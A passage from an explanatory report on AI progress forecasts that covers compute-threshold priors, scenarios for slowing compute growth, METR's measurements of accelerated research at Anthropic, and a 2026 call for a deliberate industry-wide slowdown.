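| 1.4x | 0.15 | 3.2% |

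The total chance of reaching the threshold over a 2,000-fold increase in compute is 52%. That increase takes six years if compute grows 3.55-fold a year, but more than 22 years if it grows 1.4-fold a year. Under these assumptions, the threshold should be reached either fairly soon or possibly much later.

Tom Davidson developed a more formal approach in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He treated years of research, numbers of researchers or amounts of compute as repeated trials, and used the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020 as evidence about the odds. In its simplest form, the chance of success after n failed trials is

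1 / (1/p + n)

where p is the chance on the first trial. If p is 20% and a trial is a tenfold increase in compute, the chance per trial falls to 12% after a 2,000-fold increase without success. At 1.4-fold growth, the yearly chance is then 1.9% instead of 3.2%, because the failures suggest that the threshold is harder to reach than it seemed. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* notes that the results depend very heavily on p, which forecasters choose by subjective comparison with other technologies.

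Counting only training compute exaggerates the fall in the yearly chance of reaching a threshold, since better algorithms also bring the threshold closer. If that chance depends on effective compute and starts at the same 11.6%, it falls to about 7% with algorithmic efficiency still tripling every year, and to about 4% with effective compute growing only 2.1-fold a year, the estimate for algorithms whose gains depend on scale.

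Each tenfold increase in compute also need not carry the same chance of automating AI research. If current systems are already close, much of that chance falls in the next few years, whatever happens to compute afterwards. If some missing ability, such as judgment on open-ended problems, requires a new idea, time and researchers may matter more than compute.

The low chance after 2028 also applies only to futures in which AI has not become a transformative commercial success. That disappointment would itself be a reason to expect a distant threshold, even without slower compute growth. The threshold argument therefore helps show how a forecast should change if the 2020s end without a breakthrough, but it is little help in estimating how likely a breakthrough is.

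### Scenarios and forecasters

The scenarios below differ in what stops compute growth or what makes up for the lost growth. The last column applies the proportional model to doubling times of 7 and 4 months.

| Scenario | Cause | Date | Growth in compute | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend to 2030 | Investors keep paying for larger systems | No slowdown before 2030 | 4–5x a year | Unchanged |
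| Nesov's first step | Too few 5 GW systems | After 2026 | About 2x a year | About 12 or 7 months |
| Nesov's second step | Budgets stop rising | After 2028–2030 | 1.4x a year | About 26 or 15 months |
| Investment collapse | Lenders lose confidence | Any year | Little or none for a few years | Progress slows each year |
| Automated research | AI raises research effort faster than compute growth falls | May have begun in 2026 | Any | 4 months or less |
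| Deliberate pacing | Companies or states limit development | When they agree | Depends on the limits | Depends on the limits |

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes the first scenario. The *International AI Safety Report* falls between that scenario and an investment collapse, because it warns that weak revenue could lead companies to cut back.

In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho expected a more gradual slowdown. If longer lead times reduced growth in a developer's total compute to about twofold a year, the effect on horizons would resemble Nesov's first step. They also expected developers to keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two more years by giving it a larger share of the total. Experiments would then run short of compute first, and algorithmic progress could slow before growth in the largest training runs did.

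Ord forecasts that progress will slow a little in 2026 and appreciably from 2027, which is earlier than Nesov's second step. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which counts against Ord's forecast for 2026, at least on tasks that are easy to check. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months. It was not confident in that judgment, which changed several times during the investigation, but if it is right, Ord's slowdown would come no earlier than late 2027.

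A collapse in investment would differ from Nesov's second step mainly in its first years. In the proportional model, horizon growth eventually stops if compute stops growing. But developers would still have their existing chips and would probably find better uses for them for several years. Progress would fade gradually, unless layoffs and cancelled projects also disrupted research.

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, is the best-known source of forecasts in which automated research takes over. In its model, each doubling of the time horizon can be easier than the last, so the horizon can grow faster than exponentially. According to METR, changing only how quickly the doublings get easier can move the forecast date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Zvi considers the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline,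 while Naam finds that AI performance on OpenAI's real research tasks is far behind it.

Anthropic's results make this scenario more plausible than it was when Nesov and Whitfill et al. wrote. But a doubling of the pace of progress while compute is growing fast does not show that AI labour could offset a severe slowdown in compute growth. If Tadepalli is right, more than half of the acceleration came from sources other than AI labour, including additional R&D compute, which would become scarce in a slowdown.

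A deliberate slowdown in AI development became a serious possibility in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for one across the industry so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it. Anthropic had not visibly slowed by October. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted that Amodei published his appeal while METR was still measuring Anthropic's acceleration.

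If companies or states deliberately slowed AI development, the effect would depend on what they restricted. If they delayed training runs but kept building data centers, computing power would accumulate, and a later run could make up much of the delayed progress at once. Limits on R&D compute would also slow the search for better algorithms. Tadepalli argues that such limits become more attractive if the recent acceleration is due to compute as well as AI labour.
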